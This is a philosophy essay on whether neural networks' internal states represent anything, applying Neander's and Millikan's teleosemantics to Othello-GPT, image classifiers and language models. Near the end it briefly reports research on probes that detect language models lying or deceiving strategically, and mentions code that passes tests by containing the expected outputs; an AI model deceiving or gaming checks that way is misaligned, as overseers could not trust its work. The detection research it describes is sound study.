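Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, describes how to test claims about representation in language-processing networks. She divides a network in two at some layer. The *encoder* turns an input s into an activation vector h(s), and the *decoder* turns h(s) into an output. These correspond closely to a producer and a consumer, and Harding intends her framework to suit both Neander's kind of theory and Millikan's. She proposes that a pattern of activations represents a property Z if:

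1. the activations carry information about Z;
2. the network uses that information to perform its task; and
3. an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent whether an input has Z.

Harding imagines that BERT, a language model from 2018, has been fine-tuned to judge whether sentences are grammatical, and that it wrongly rejects "John danced waltzes across the room", perhaps because it represented "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, researchers could first train a probe to read parts of speech from the activations. They could then remove the information about parts of speech, while disturbing as little else as possible, and check whether the network's judgements get worse. Finally, they could alter the activation for "waltzes" to resemble those for nouns. If BERT then accepts the sentence, there is good reason to say it had misrepresented the word.

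The product w₂x₂ fails the second criterion because removing it improves the network's performance. Harding's test of use is therefore closer to a test of function than a test for any change in the output would be.

For Harding, a state is incorrect when it leads the decoder to treat an input as having a property the input lacks. This can happen because the encoder malfunctions, or because the inputs have changed so that the old signs of a property are no longer reliable, even though the encoder works as usual. Harding notes that followers of Neander's 1995 theory will usually deny that the second case is misrepresentation.

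Yetman proposes four jointly sufficient conditions for representation: the state carries information about something, the system can exploit this information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to that thing, and the state plays a causal role in the behaviour. Yetman leaves out the possibility of error, which Harding includes partly because misrepresentation should explain failure. Yetman argues that success and failure depend on more than the representation. For example, a driver who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost, while one whose map shows only the highways correctly will do well by staying on them.

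These examples do not threaten Millikan's theory, because it makes content depend on past successes, so one driver who misreads a map doesn't change what the map means. The examples also don't show that a theory of content can do without the notion of error. The second map is useful despite being wrong about most streets, and we can say that only if we already know what the map represents. Yetman's conditions might still be enough to establish that a network has representations, which is their only purpose. Yetman explicitly leaves open what the representations are about.

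Harding and Yetman also disagree about tasks. Harding's criteria apply to one task at a time, whereas Yetman thinks that a map of Toronto should help explain any trip across the city. Teleosemantics partly supports both views. A state's content depends on the tasks training shaped it for, but the state keeps that content when someone uses the network for something else.

### Othello-GPT

The most discussed experiment of this kind uses the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2023) trained a network on millions of games, each written as a list of moves such as "F5 D6 C3", with no description of the board or the rules.

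At its best, the network predicted a legal move 99.99 per cent of the time. To check that it hadn't memorised games, the team trained it again without a quarter of the possible games and tested it on the full range. It still predicted legal moves 99.98 per cent of the time. This makes memorisation very unlikely, but it does not show that the network represents the board. Yetman points out that a driver who reaches an unfamiliar school may have a map, but may also have tried every road.

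Li and colleagues then trained probes to tell from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) report in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* that the error rate was only 1.7 per cent. They also raise the worry that the activations might merely record the list of moves, and that the probe might have learned the rules of Othello and worked out the board by itself.

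The interventions address this worry. Li and colleagues altered the activations so that the probe's output showed one disc in the other colour, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, the predictions contained about 2.7 errors on average without the alteration and about 0.1 with it. The method also worked for boards that no legal game could reach. If the network had kept only a list of moves, it is hard to see how changing the activations that the probe decoded as one disc could have had such orderly effects.

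The probes that succeeded in this study were non-linear. Later in 2023, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found a simpler code in the same network. As Yetman reports, they successfully trained linear probes to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. They could then flip a disc by adding a single vector to the activations at each layer, and the predicted moves changed to fit the new board.

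A simplified case shows why the choice of categories mattered. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, and let t be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. Whether the disc is "mine" is then given by

m = ct.

Suppose the activations contain m and t, that c and t are independent, and that each player is to move half the time. Since m = ct and c² = 1, the average of cm equals the average of t, which is zero. The average of ct is also zero. A linear probe, which can only add up multiples of m and t, will therefore learn nothing about whether the disc is black. A non-linear probe can multiply m by t and recover c exactly.

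The code suits how later layers use it. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player making it, so a later layer can use "mine" and "yours" directly, but to use "black" it would also have to account for whose turn it is. Here the consumer helps explain both what information the state carries and in what form.

The two accounts assign different contents to a middle-layer state that the probe decodes as "the disc on E3 is yours". The producer is the part of the network that computes this state from the moves, and the consumer is the part that uses it to predict the next move. On Neander's rule, extended beyond perception, the content is roughly "the moves so far leave E3 yours", because the producer responds to the listed moves. On Millikan's rule, the content is "E3 is yours", because the predictions succeed when the state matches the game that the next move comes from.

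These contents are almost always true or false together, because the moves in a game determine the board. But suppose someone recording a real game writes down a wrong but legal move. The network then produces the state that fits the written moves. This state is correct on Neander's rule but false on Millikan's, because the players' next move depends on the discs actually on the board. Flipping a disc by intervention produces a misrepresentation on both accounts.

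Nanda and colleagues also found that late in a game the network often computes its next move before it computes the board state. By then almost every empty square is a legal move, so the network can choose one without computing the colours of the pieces. The representation of the board state may still have its usual content, because a part can keep its function even when nothing uses it on a particular occasion.

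A 2025 paper by Vafa and colleagues, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, gives more reason for caution about how much of the board the network represents. They gave an Othello-trained network further training to output whole boards. When it got the board wrong, the wrong board often had the same legal next moves as the right one. A consumer-based account would lead us to expect this, because training rewarded the network for predicting moves, not for tracking discs that don't affect them. The errors might suggest that "E3 is yours" is too specific, but a separate state for each disc would still be useful, because a disc that doesn't matter in one position may matter in the next.

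### Water or waterbird?

The accounts also disagree about image classifiers, in a case that involves no misprints. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019) cut birds out of photographs, pasted them onto new backgrounds, and trained a network to label each bird as a waterbird or a land bird. In the training pictures, about 95 per cent of the birds of each kind had the matching background, water or land.

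| Training pictures | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1,057 | 56 |
| Land bird | 184 | 3,498 |

A network that used only the background would label 4,555 of the 4,795 pictures correctly, or 95 per cent. Networks with ordinary training relied heavily on the background. They labelled about 97 per cent of pictures correctly on average, but only about 60 per cent for the combination of bird and background where they did worst. Sagawa and colleagues raised the lower figure to well over 80 per cent by training networks to do well on their worst group and limiting how closely they could fit the training pictures.

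Suppose one feature in such a network becomes active whenever the picture shows water, and its activity pushes the output towards "waterbird". (A real network uses many features of both the bird and the background.) Neander's rule gives the feature the content "water", because that is what the earlier layers respond to. On Millikan's procedure, the consumer is the last layer, whose function is to produce the right label. Its responses to this feature succeeded when the picture showed a waterbird, so the content is "waterbird".

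When the network is given a picture of a land bird at a lake, the feature's activation is therefore correct on Neander's account and mistaken on Millikan's, as with the frog's response to a pellet. The feature would be active 1,241 times in the training pictures. On Millikan's account, 184 of these activations (about 15 per cent) would be mistakes, while on Neander's none would be.

Both accounts can agree that the final label is wrong, because the people who label the pictures have settled what "waterbird" means. They disagree about where the mistake begins. Millikan would say that the last layer received a false signal, while Neander could say that it received a true signal about water and produced the wrong label from it. Baker and colleagues call this second kind of error *misuse*, where a state carries good information but the system uses it wrongly.

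Later work on the same pictures may seem to favour Neander. In *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022), Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson retrained only the last layer of an ordinary network, using a smaller set of pictures in which the four combinations were equally common. Accuracy in the worst group rose to more than 90 per cent. The earlier layers had evidently carried plenty of information about the birds all along, but the old last layer had given too much weight to the background. The part that needed repair was therefore the last layer, even though the false labels might have suggested a fault in the earlier ones.

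Millikan can reply that retraining gave the features a new consumer, with its own history of successes, and that this consumer may hardly use the water feature. The feature could have meant "waterbird" for the old last layer without meaning this for the new one. Her account also explains why a picture of a lake made the old network more likely to output "waterbird", which interpreting the feature as "water" does not explain.

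The history is more complicated than this, because the networks had learned to classify ordinary photographs before they were trained on these birds. A water feature could have developed then, perhaps because it helped to identify boats. Harding raises the general problem that pre-training and fine-tuning have different objectives, so it is unclear which of them fixes a network's task. On Neander's account, the feature could mean "water" throughout, while on Millikan's it may have begun with a content related to boats and acquired the content "waterbird" later.

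The feature may not even represent water. It responds to water through pixels, and training may have favoured it only for responding to blue ripples in the image. Neander's second clause rules out the ripples as what the feature represents if responding to them was a means of responding to water. This is hard to tell because the ripples predicted the label about as well as the water did in these pictures. If the feature also responded to brown ponds and white surf, that would be some evidence that it represents something beyond the image.

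### One state, many readers

So far the producer has been everything before a state and the consumer everything after it. But there are many places to divide a network. Each layer uses the activations of earlier layers and produces activations for later ones. In a transformer, a layer adds its results to a running total,

xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + fₖ(xₖ),

so what an early layer adds can remain available to every layer after it.

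Baker and colleagues see little difficulty in identifying the user of a state. They take it to be whatever process takes the state as input and performs the task in question. This could be the next layer, the whole network or even a scientist who reads the state for her own purposes. A state will therefore have different users for different tasks.

The choice matters more for a consumer-based theory of content. Suppose a feature activates after an opening quotation mark. One later component uses it to predict the closing mark, and another uses it to make the next words sound like speech. If the quotation is the title of a legal document, the feature helps the first component predict correctly but causes the second to favor the wrong words. Millikan could say that the feature has two contents, "there is an open quotation" and "someone is speaking", and that only the first is true here. That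 is not absurd, but a state used by a hundred components might then have a hundred contents.

Many components that read the same internal state need it to match the same thing. In Othello-GPT, a component that checks whether D3 is a legal move and one that checks F3 may both use the state for the disc on E3, and both succeed only if that state matches the disc.

Neander's account seems better off if the feature has only one producer, because the feature then needs only one content. But it may have several producers. An early layer could add to the feature in response to a quotation mark, and a later layer could add to it in response to "she said". Having several producers then raises the same difficulty as having several consumers. Shea's varitel semantics avoids both difficulties by starting from the whole network's task, although one still has to find the states that contribute to that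 task.

Researchers can now follow some of these connections. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied Anthropic's circuit tracing method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Given the words "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model predicts "Austin". The researchers found features related to Texas that linked those for Dallas to those that promote the word "Austin". When they suppressed the Texas features and activated ones for California, the model predicted "Sacramento".

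This identifies a producer and a consumer far more precisely than dividing the network into earlier and later layers. The Texas features receive input from features for Dallas, and later features use them to select a capital. But the researchers traced these steps in a substitute network, which they had trained to imitate parts of the original. Training selected the original's weights for predicting text and the substitute's weights for imitating the original. The functions relevant to the model's own representations are the original's, so one must also show that its parts work in the same way as the substitute's. The experiment with California, which changed the original model's output, is evidence that they do.

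### Neurons, directions and learned features

The substitute network raises the question of which physical or computational state is the vehicle. The simplest candidate is a single artificial neuron, meaning one number in a layer, but one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A layer can also carry more features than it has neurons, which researchers call *superposition*.

Two neurons are enough to show how it works. Let three features correspond to three arrows of length 1, at 120 degrees to one another:

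a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

If only the first feature is present, the activations equal a. A later layer that measures how far the activations point along each arrow gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which identifies the feature. If the features for a and b are both present, it gets 0.5, 0.5 and −1, which still identifies them. If all three are present, the arrows cancel out, and the result is the same as if none were. This does little harm as long as all three rarely occur together.

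No neuron here stands for one feature, so assigning contents to individual neurons would give only confusing ones. Directions are better candidates, but they bring a new kind of failure. When all three features are present, the network responds as if none were. Each producer has added the right arrow and the later layer has read the total in its usual way, so it isn't obvious which part has failed.

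A layer contains endlessly many directions, so researchers need a way to choose among them. One popular tool is the *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a small number of features at a time. In 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied this tool to Claude 3 Sonnet and found many features, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge. Yetman recounts that when the researchers fixed this feature at ten times its original activation value, the model mentioned the bridge where it otherwise wouldn't have, and even identified itself as the bridge.

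Yetman thinks that such features appear to meet all four conditions for representation. For a teleosemanticist, the intervention is suggestive but indirect evidence, because it shows what the later layers are disposed to do, while their function depends on what they did during training. Training shaped those layers to respond to activations of ordinary strength and may never have produced one ten times as strong. The model's response to such an activation is a bit like a frog's response to an electric current passed through its brain. Smaller changes, within the range that occurs on ordinary text, are better evidence.

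One vehicle may also have several contents, so that removing one kind of information damages another. Harding proposes using probes to check for this, and Yetman agrees. For instance, after an intervention on part of speech, a probe for grammatical number should give nearly the same results as before. If it doesn't, the two kinds of information may be inseparable in that state.

### Similar networks

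Comparing whole networks might avoid these choices. If networks with different designs and training data arrive at similar internal structures, perhaps this is because they all represent the same world. Huh and colleagues (2024) argued for something like this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They found that as models become larger and more capable, their activations become more alike, even when one model works with images and the other with text. They suggested that the models are converging on the structure of a single underlying reality.

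The measure they used compares how similar two inputs' activations are in one network (K_f) with how similar they are in another (K_g). The networks are well aligned if K_f and K_g agree across many pairs of inputs.

Landau and Keren argue that such alignment cannot tell us what the networks represent. It is a pattern of correlations, so it leaves the disjunction problem where it was. The bird pictures make the point concrete. Let one network compute f, which is 1 for waterbirds and −1 for land birds, and let another compute g, which is 1 for water backgrounds and −1 for land. Define the similarity of two pictures as the product of their values. Since f and g agree on 95 per cent of the training pictures, the two networks assign the same similarity to

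0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905,

or about 90 per cent of pairs. One network responds to birds and the other ignores them, yet they are closely aligned.

A defender of the hypothesis could answer that the more interesting cases are those in which the inputs differ. An image model never receives words and a text model never receives pixels, so if they have similar structures, the most likely explanation is that the pictures and texts are about the same things. This is a good reason to think that the world helps to cause the structure, but in teleosemantics causation isn't enough for representation. Fire causes smoke, but smoke doesn't ordinarily have the function of representing fire. To show that a state in either network represents something in the world, one would still have to say what the state's function is.

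The finding itself is also disputed. Landau and Keren report that Gröger and colleagues (2026) found mathematical reasons to expect larger models to align more by chance. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for this, much of the apparent convergence disappeared, although some similarity in local structure remained.

Landau and Keren recommend identifying the vehicles inside a network and the later parts that use them. *Neural stitching*, which Baker and colleagues describe, goes some way towards this. Researchers feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another. If the combined network performs nearly as well, the consumers in the second network can use the states that the first produced. This is stronger evidence of shared representation than alignment because it tests what the states do. But two classifiers that had both learned to rely on water would also pass, and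 the stitched network would still label land birds at lakes as waterbirds.

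## What language models represent, the dispute from 2023 to 2026

A language model learns from text, so the states inside it might be about the text, about the things the text describes, or about what the writers believed. For example, a state that occurs whenever a model completes the sentence "The capital of Poland is" could represent that Warsaw is the capital, that "Warsaw" usually comes next, or that people think Warsaw is the capital. As long as all three are true, we can't tell from the model's correct answers which one the state represents.

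### The vector grounding problem

The worry that a computer's states are only about other symbols is older than language models. In 1990, Stevan Harnad compared a symbol-processing program to someone who tries to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller updated the worry in 2020 with a story in which two castaways on neighbouring islands exchange messages by telegraph and a very clever octopus taps the cable. The octopus learns which signals tend to follow which, cuts the cable and answers the messages itself. Its answers may make sense to the castaways, but it seems to mean nothing by "coconut", because it has only dealt with signals.

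Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that language models can escape the octopus's predicament. They distinguish five relations that researchers call "grounding" and hold that only *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents, matters here. Connecting the word "football" with stored images of kicking doesn't help, because we would still have to explain what connects the images with football. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, accepts this point but thinks the problem remains unsolved.

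The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), gives two conditions for referential grounding. A state must stand in the right causal and informational relations to something in the world, and a history of selection must have given it the function of carrying that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière defend the first condition by appealing to testimony. Hardly anyone has been near enriched uranium, yet people who have only read about it can think about it. They argue that a model trained on what people write about uranium is connected to it through the same chain of testimony. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, raises the difficulty that people often use words when the things they refer to are absent, as in talk about the past, the future or fiction, so "coconut" is a poor sign that there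 is a coconut nearby. But text can carry information about coconuts in general without being a sign of any particular one. For example, people write "coconuts float" more often than "coconuts sink" because coconuts float.

The second condition is harder to meet, because the information has to explain why training kept the state. The traditional worries about determinate content are hard to set aside here, although Coelho Mollo and Millière think they are misguided if theories of representation are meant to be scientific. A state that carries information about Warsaw also carries information about sentences that mention Warsaw, and the dispute is about which of these it has the *function* of carrying.

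### What pre-training selects for

Pre-training rewards a network for giving a high probability to the token that actually came next, whether or not that token made the sentence true. Suppose the words "The capital of Australia is" occur many times in the training text, followed by "Canberra" 95 per cent of the time and by "Sydney" the other 5 per cent. A network that gives these words probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05 has an average loss of

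−0.95 ln 0.95 − 0.05 ln 0.05 ≈ 0.20.

A network that is nearly certain of the right answer, with probabilities of 0.999 and 0.001, has an average loss of

−0.95 ln 0.999 − 0.05 ln 0.001 ≈ 0.35.

Training would therefore push the second network towards reproducing the writers' mistakes.

*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (Grindrod 2024) offers another reason to doubt that pre-training gives a model's states functions that involve the world. A model could learn from a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing. It would presumably become very good at predicting that language too, although its states could be about nothing except the language itself.

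Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that tracking the world can be a means of predicting text. There are far more ways to describe situations than there are situations. If a body of text expresses 1,000 facts in 50 ways each, a network that memorises the sentences has to store 50,000 items, while one that learns the facts and the ways of expressing them separately needs only 1,050. Training should therefore favour states that track what sentences expressing the same fact have in common. Their best example is the Othello network, which developed states for the discs because these helped it to predict moves. They make this argument more tentatively than the one about fine-tuning, and expect it to hold only in limited domains, since ordinary text lacks the fixed rules of a game.

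Grindrod's artificial language doesn't refute this argument, because a state's function depends on the text that actually shaped it. A similar state in another network could have a different function or none. But what 50 sentences have in common may be a widespread mistake rather than a fact. For example, writers have many ways of saying that people use only a tenth of their brains, and a network saves as much space by storing that myth once as it would by storing a fact once. So compression gives a reason to expect states about something other than the words themselves, but that could be the world or what writers believe about it.

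Levinstein and Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), compare training with evolution. Evolution rewards reproduction, not true belief, but animals that track the truth often do better, and training to predict text could favour tracking the truth in the same way. Goldstein and Levinstein go further in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, arguing that language models satisfy the key conditions of informational, causal, structural and teleosemantic theories of representation. They find the evidence inconclusive on whether the models also have the stable dispositions to act that beliefs and desires require. The comparison with evolution answers the objection that a system trained for one thing can't represent another, but it doesn't show that any particular state tracks the truth.

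Under Neander's rule, whether a network represents the world depends on whether it came to respond to text as a means of responding to the world. The words in the prompt would correspond to the light that reaches a toad's eye, and a successful prediction to the food the toad catches. On her account, content depends on what the producer responds to, not on what it gains by responding, so it is no objection that training rewards only predictions.

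Fiction is a more serious obstacle. If a true report and a story both contain the sentence "a cat has climbed onto a roof", they put the network in the same state, and that state helps to predict the text that follows in both. If training favoured the state for responding to a cat on a roof, it is hard to explain why the state works equally well when there is no cat. Its content seems closer to "according to this text, a cat is on the roof".

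Millikan's rule gives a similar result for a different reason. In pre-training, the model's use of a state succeeds when the writer continues as predicted, and the writer of a story continues as if there were a cat.

Coelho Mollo and Millière also suggest that a prompt can briefly give a model a task that involves the world. They mention an experiment in which a few examples taught a model to match colour words with RGB values. But examples in a prompt change only the model's activations, not its weights, and the changes don't outlast the conversation, so it is doubtful whether this counts as selection.

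### Facts or statistics?

Williams proposes a way to find out whether a pre-trained model relies on facts about the world or only on facts about text. The proposal starts from structural correspondences between activations and the world. In 2021, for example, Abdou and colleagues found that prompts with words for similar colours produced similar activations in models trained only on text. The arrangement of the activations partly matched that of the colours as people see them.

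This match could be a by-product of how people use colour words. They use words for similar colours in similar contexts, so a model whose states represented only the use of those words would match the colours as well. Williams, like Shea, holds that a correspondence helps to fix content only if the system exploits it. This requires that later layers be sensitive to the relations among the activations, and that the closeness of the match help to explain the system's success at its task.

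Some evidence suggests that later layers are sensitive to such relations. Williams describes work by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024), who found that models answered questions about capital cities partly by adding a vector to an activation. Adding the vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" also turned "China" into "Beijing", though in 37 per cent of cases it had no effect. This doesn't settle whether the relation corresponds to one between words or one between places, because "Poland" and "Warsaw" are related in text much as the country and the city are in the world.

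To decide what a model represents, one has to know what counts as success for it. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone hears about it for a short while. A model that still outputs "Warsaw" has failed if its task is to name the capital, but has succeeded if its task is to predict what people write. Williams takes prediction to be the task of a purely pre-trained model, because that is what its training stabilised. Such a model might still use states about real capitals to make its predictions. For instance, it could imitate someone who is bad at geography by starting from the true answer and changing it.

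Researchers could test this by adjusting the activations in two ways, either closer to the real pairs of countries and capitals or closer to the pairs of words that occur together most often. The two sets of pairs probably differ for Australia and Nigeria, since people may well mention Sydney and Lagos more often than Canberra and Abuja. If the first adjustment improves the model's predictions more, the model exploits a correspondence with the world.

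An experiment by Chen and colleagues (2023) comes close to this. They trained probes to read latitude and longitude from the activations of two models, then shifted a city's activations away from its true location. The models became much worse at naming the country the city is in. Williams points out, however, that both models had only been pre-trained, so the relevant measure was whether their answers were probable, not whether they were correct. Chen and colleagues also did not compare the effect of this intervention with the effect of disturbing a match to word statistics.

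### What fine-tuning selects for

Coelho Mollo and Millière rest their main argument on fine-tuning. In their example, judges compare pairs of answers and choose the more truthful answer in each pair. Developers can then use a method called *direct preference optimisation*, which adjusts the model to lower

−log σ(β[log (p(a)/p₀(a)) − log (p(b)/p₀(b))]).

Here a is the answer the judges preferred and b the one they rejected. The model assigned an answer probability p₀ before this stage and assigns it p now, σ is the same function as in word2vec, and β controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. The loss falls as a becomes more likely and b less likely. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that this process selects states because they carry information about whatever makes answers true. The model can still be wrong, because a state whose function is to track the facts may fail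 to do so.

But truth doesn't appear in the formula. The judges decide which answer is a, and if they prefer a false one, training makes the false one likelier. Cojocariu objects on these lines that the model only borrows its link to the world from the people who rate its answers. *Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) draws a more specific conclusion. It argues that the states of pre-trained models represent statistics about which words occur together, much as Mallory argued for word2vec, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs, as expressed in the text and in the raters' labels. (It adds that states directed at the world are not necessary for every kind of competence in dealing with the world, and in particular not for understanding.)

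Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that a state can be about the world even if it came to be so through dependence on other people. A student who learns chemistry by trying to get good marks usually ends up with beliefs about chemicals, not about the teacher. However, a student can do an experiment and discover that the teacher was wrong.

The kind of mistake the judges make also matters. Suppose judges make ten judgements on each of 100 questions, choosing between one true and one false answer. One group makes scattered mistakes and chooses the true answer nine times out of ten on every question. Another group is always right about 90 of the questions and always wrong about the other ten, which concern popular myths. Both groups are right 90 per cent of the time, but the first group's choices make the true answer likelier on every question, while the second group's make the false answer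 likelier on the ten about myths. A state that tracked the truth would therefore serve the model well under the first group, but a state that tracked what the judges believe would serve it better under the second.

Even with the first group, Millikan's rule seems to favour a content about the judges. An answer succeeded if they approved of it, and its truth only helps to explain why they approved, so the least detailed explanation of the success can leave out whether the answer was true.

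Declarative sentences, on her account, survive by producing true beliefs, even though hearers too can respond only to what seems true. This suggests that truth could also play a role in the selection of models, since developers may keep a model in use because its true answers help people. But selection among whole networks gives no particular state a function, just as it gives none to the useless weight w₃.

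Grindrod objects that it would be odd if a comparatively small stage of training determined whether a model has content, since models produced impressive text before anyone fine-tuned them. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that impressive performance and content are separate matters, since many simple animals have states with content. This seems right, but they accept a strange consequence of their view. Two models could have exactly the same weights, one through pre-training and fine-tuning and the other, by an extraordinary coincidence, through pre-training alone. The states that owe their reference to fine-tuning in the first model would not refer to anything in the world in the second, although both models would give the same answers to every question.

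### Meaning in the words alone

Grindrod instead concludes from these difficulties that a model's words may be meaningful even if its internal states are not about the world. On Millikan's theory of language, a word's function comes from its lineage, the chain of earlier uses that it copies. If an ant's trail in the sand happens to spell out a sentence, the trail means nothing, because the ant hasn't copied any earlier use of the words. A language model outputs "Warsaw" because of how people have used the word, so its output is part of that word's lineage.

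The theory shouldn't count every copying device as a meaningful speaker. Grindrod considers a simple program that chooses each word by looking only at the one before. Its analysis of text is supposedly too shallow for the functions of words to explain its choices, while a large model's analysis is deep enough. But this looks like a difference of degree, because the simple program also reproduces patterns that come from how people use words. For example, "York" often follows "New" because people use the two words to talk about a place.

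Grindrod gets a similar result from Gareth Evans's theory of names. Evans also spoke of producers and consumers, but he meant people who use a name. Producers deal directly with the thing named, while consumers rely on information that others pass on. Everyone alive today is a consumer of the name "Aristotle", and a language model would be a consumer of every name it uses.

If Grindrod is right, "Warsaw is the capital of Poland" means the same in a model's output as in an atlas. But this leaves open what the model's activations represent, because they are not words and the model didn't copy them from speakers. A system could produce meaningful sentences about Warsaw using internal states that are only about text.

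### When a judge's opinion doesn't decide

Developers also train models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and code. If a model answers that 17 × 24 is 408, the program compares this with a stored answer, so nobody has to find it convincing. If the stored answer is right, Millikan's rule then gives a content much closer to the mathematical fact. With code, the checking program runs what the model wrote. If it tests a sorting function on three lists, code that can sort any list will pass, but so will code that merely contains the three sorted lists. More varied tests narrow the gap between passing and being correct, and a formal proof checker nearly closes it, because it is built to accept only valid proofs.

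Neander's causal requirement is hard to apply to mathematics, because the fact that 17 × 24 is 408 doesn't cause anything. She could say that the network responds to the written numerals, but then it wouldn't be misrepresenting the product if it answered 418. Her theory wasn't meant to cover arithmetic, so this problem limits how far the theory can be extended but doesn't show that it is wrong about what toads represent.

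Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that connecting a language model to a robot body is enough for referential grounding. In SayCan, a system from 2022, a language model divides an instruction into steps for a robot. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded, so its states represent whatever they represented before it was connected to the robot. They also doubt that CLIP, a network that learns to match pictures with captions, has referential grounding, because its training rewards only the matching. Since they think that fine-tuning on text can be enough, they conclude that images and bodies are neither necessary nor sufficient for referential grounding.

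Their doubts about CLIP seem too strong, given what they accept about Othello. A state that tracks dogs will make it easier for a network to match a photograph with "a dog on a beach", just as states that track discs make moves easier to predict.

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more optimistic about systems such as RT-2, which developers fine-tuned for robot control. In a blog post on the published paper, they mention newer examples, including Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. They argue that at least some states in such systems persist because those states help choose actions that change the world as intended.

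How far this is true depends on what the training measures. When a robot model learns by imitating recorded movements, its loss measures how closely it reproduces what a human operator did. A state that tracks a cup's position helps reduce this loss because operators reach for cups where they are. But if an operator misses, training rewards the model for reproducing the miss. A robot that instead learns from its own attempts, and is rewarded only when the cup is in the sink, gets no reward for a miss.

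| What developers train on | What must hold for a state's use to succeed | How this can come apart from the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | The writer used the predicted word | The writer was mistaken or wrote fiction |
| Human approval | The judges prefer the answer | The judges share a false belief |
| Checkable answers | The answer matches the key or passes the tests | The key is wrong or the tests are incomplete |
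| Recorded robot movements | The movement matches the operator's | The operator missed |
| Results of the robot's own actions | The reward signal reports that the cup is in the sink | The sensor is faulty |

The last row shows that even this kind of training uses a proxy for the facts. But sensor faults are rare, and an explanation of the usual successes has to mention where the cup was. Neander's rule gives nearly the same content here, because the network responds to the cup through the light that reaches the camera. The two accounts differ only about whether the state represents a cup or something that looks like one, which is how they differed over the frog.

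Many recent systems combine a language model with search, external memory and other tools. If Poland moved its capital, a model with a search tool could find the new capital without any change to its weights. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content in such cases belongs to the model, some other component or the whole system over time. They suggest that different components might acquire content through different histories. If so, the search tool's link to current facts would not automatically give the model's own states new contents.

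### Features for truth

Researchers have often reported finding directions in activations that represent whether a statement is true. These directions are a good case for testing the rival proposals about content, because whether a statement is true, whether people commonly assert it and whether the judges believe it can differ.

The most recent studies mostly concern lying. *Liars' Bench* (2025), by Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues, tested lie detectors on more than 72,000 honest and dishonest responses from four models. The detectors consistently missed certain kinds of lie, especially those that could not be identified from the transcript alone. Earlier that year, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had reported better results in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Their probe caught 95 to 99 per cent of the deceptive responses in their tests, at a threshold that falsely flagged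 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses. But a model with wrong information can output a falsehood without deception, so even a perfect probe for deception would not be a probe for truth.

*Truth is Universal* (2024), by Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, concerns truth more directly. It presents a method that distinguished simple true statements from false ones with 94 per cent accuracy, and explains why earlier probes had failed. Azaria and Mitchell's 2023 probes were right 71 to 83 per cent of the time, depending on the model. When Levinstein and Herrmann tested such probes on negated statements, like "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes often did little better than chance.

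A simplified version of the explanation uses two directions. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let q be 1 for an ordinary statement and −1 for a negated one. Suppose the activation, measured from its average, is

tg + tqn,

where g and n are vectors at right angles. On ordinary statements q is 1, so the activation is t(g + n), and a probe trained only on these learns the direction g + n. A negated statement produces t(g − n), and the probe's reading is

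(g + n) · t(g − n) = t(|g|² − |n|²).

If g and n have the same length, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If n is longer, the probe gets every negated statement wrong. Training on both kinds of statement lets researchers find g, which correlates with truth in both.

In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark tested whether a direction they had found in models' activations tracked truth or only the probability of the text. Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text were poor at distinguishing true statements from false ones. Shifting activations along the direction also made models treat false statements as true. These results count against the view that the direction only tracks probability. But Marks and Tegmark acknowledged that, because their statements were simple and uncontroversial, they couldn't easily separate "true" from "commonly believed".

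An earlier method tried to avoid human opinion altogether by using no labels. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022), by Burns, Ye and colleagues, relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true. Their probe gives the statement a probability p and its negation a probability n, and training lowers

(p − (1 − n))² + min(p, n)².

The first term is smallest when the two probabilities add up to 1, and the second is smallest when one of them is zero. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was on average 4 per cent more accurate than the models' own answers.

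However, properties other than truth also fit the formula. For the myth that people use only a tenth of their brains, a perfect probe for truth gives p = 0 and n = 1, while a perfect probe for what people commonly say gives p = 1 and n = 0. Both get the best possible score, zero. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues showed in 2023 that this is a problem in practice. When they added the opinion of a character called Alice to the text, the method could find a direction for her opinion instead of the correct answer.

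### Separating "true" from "commonly asserted"

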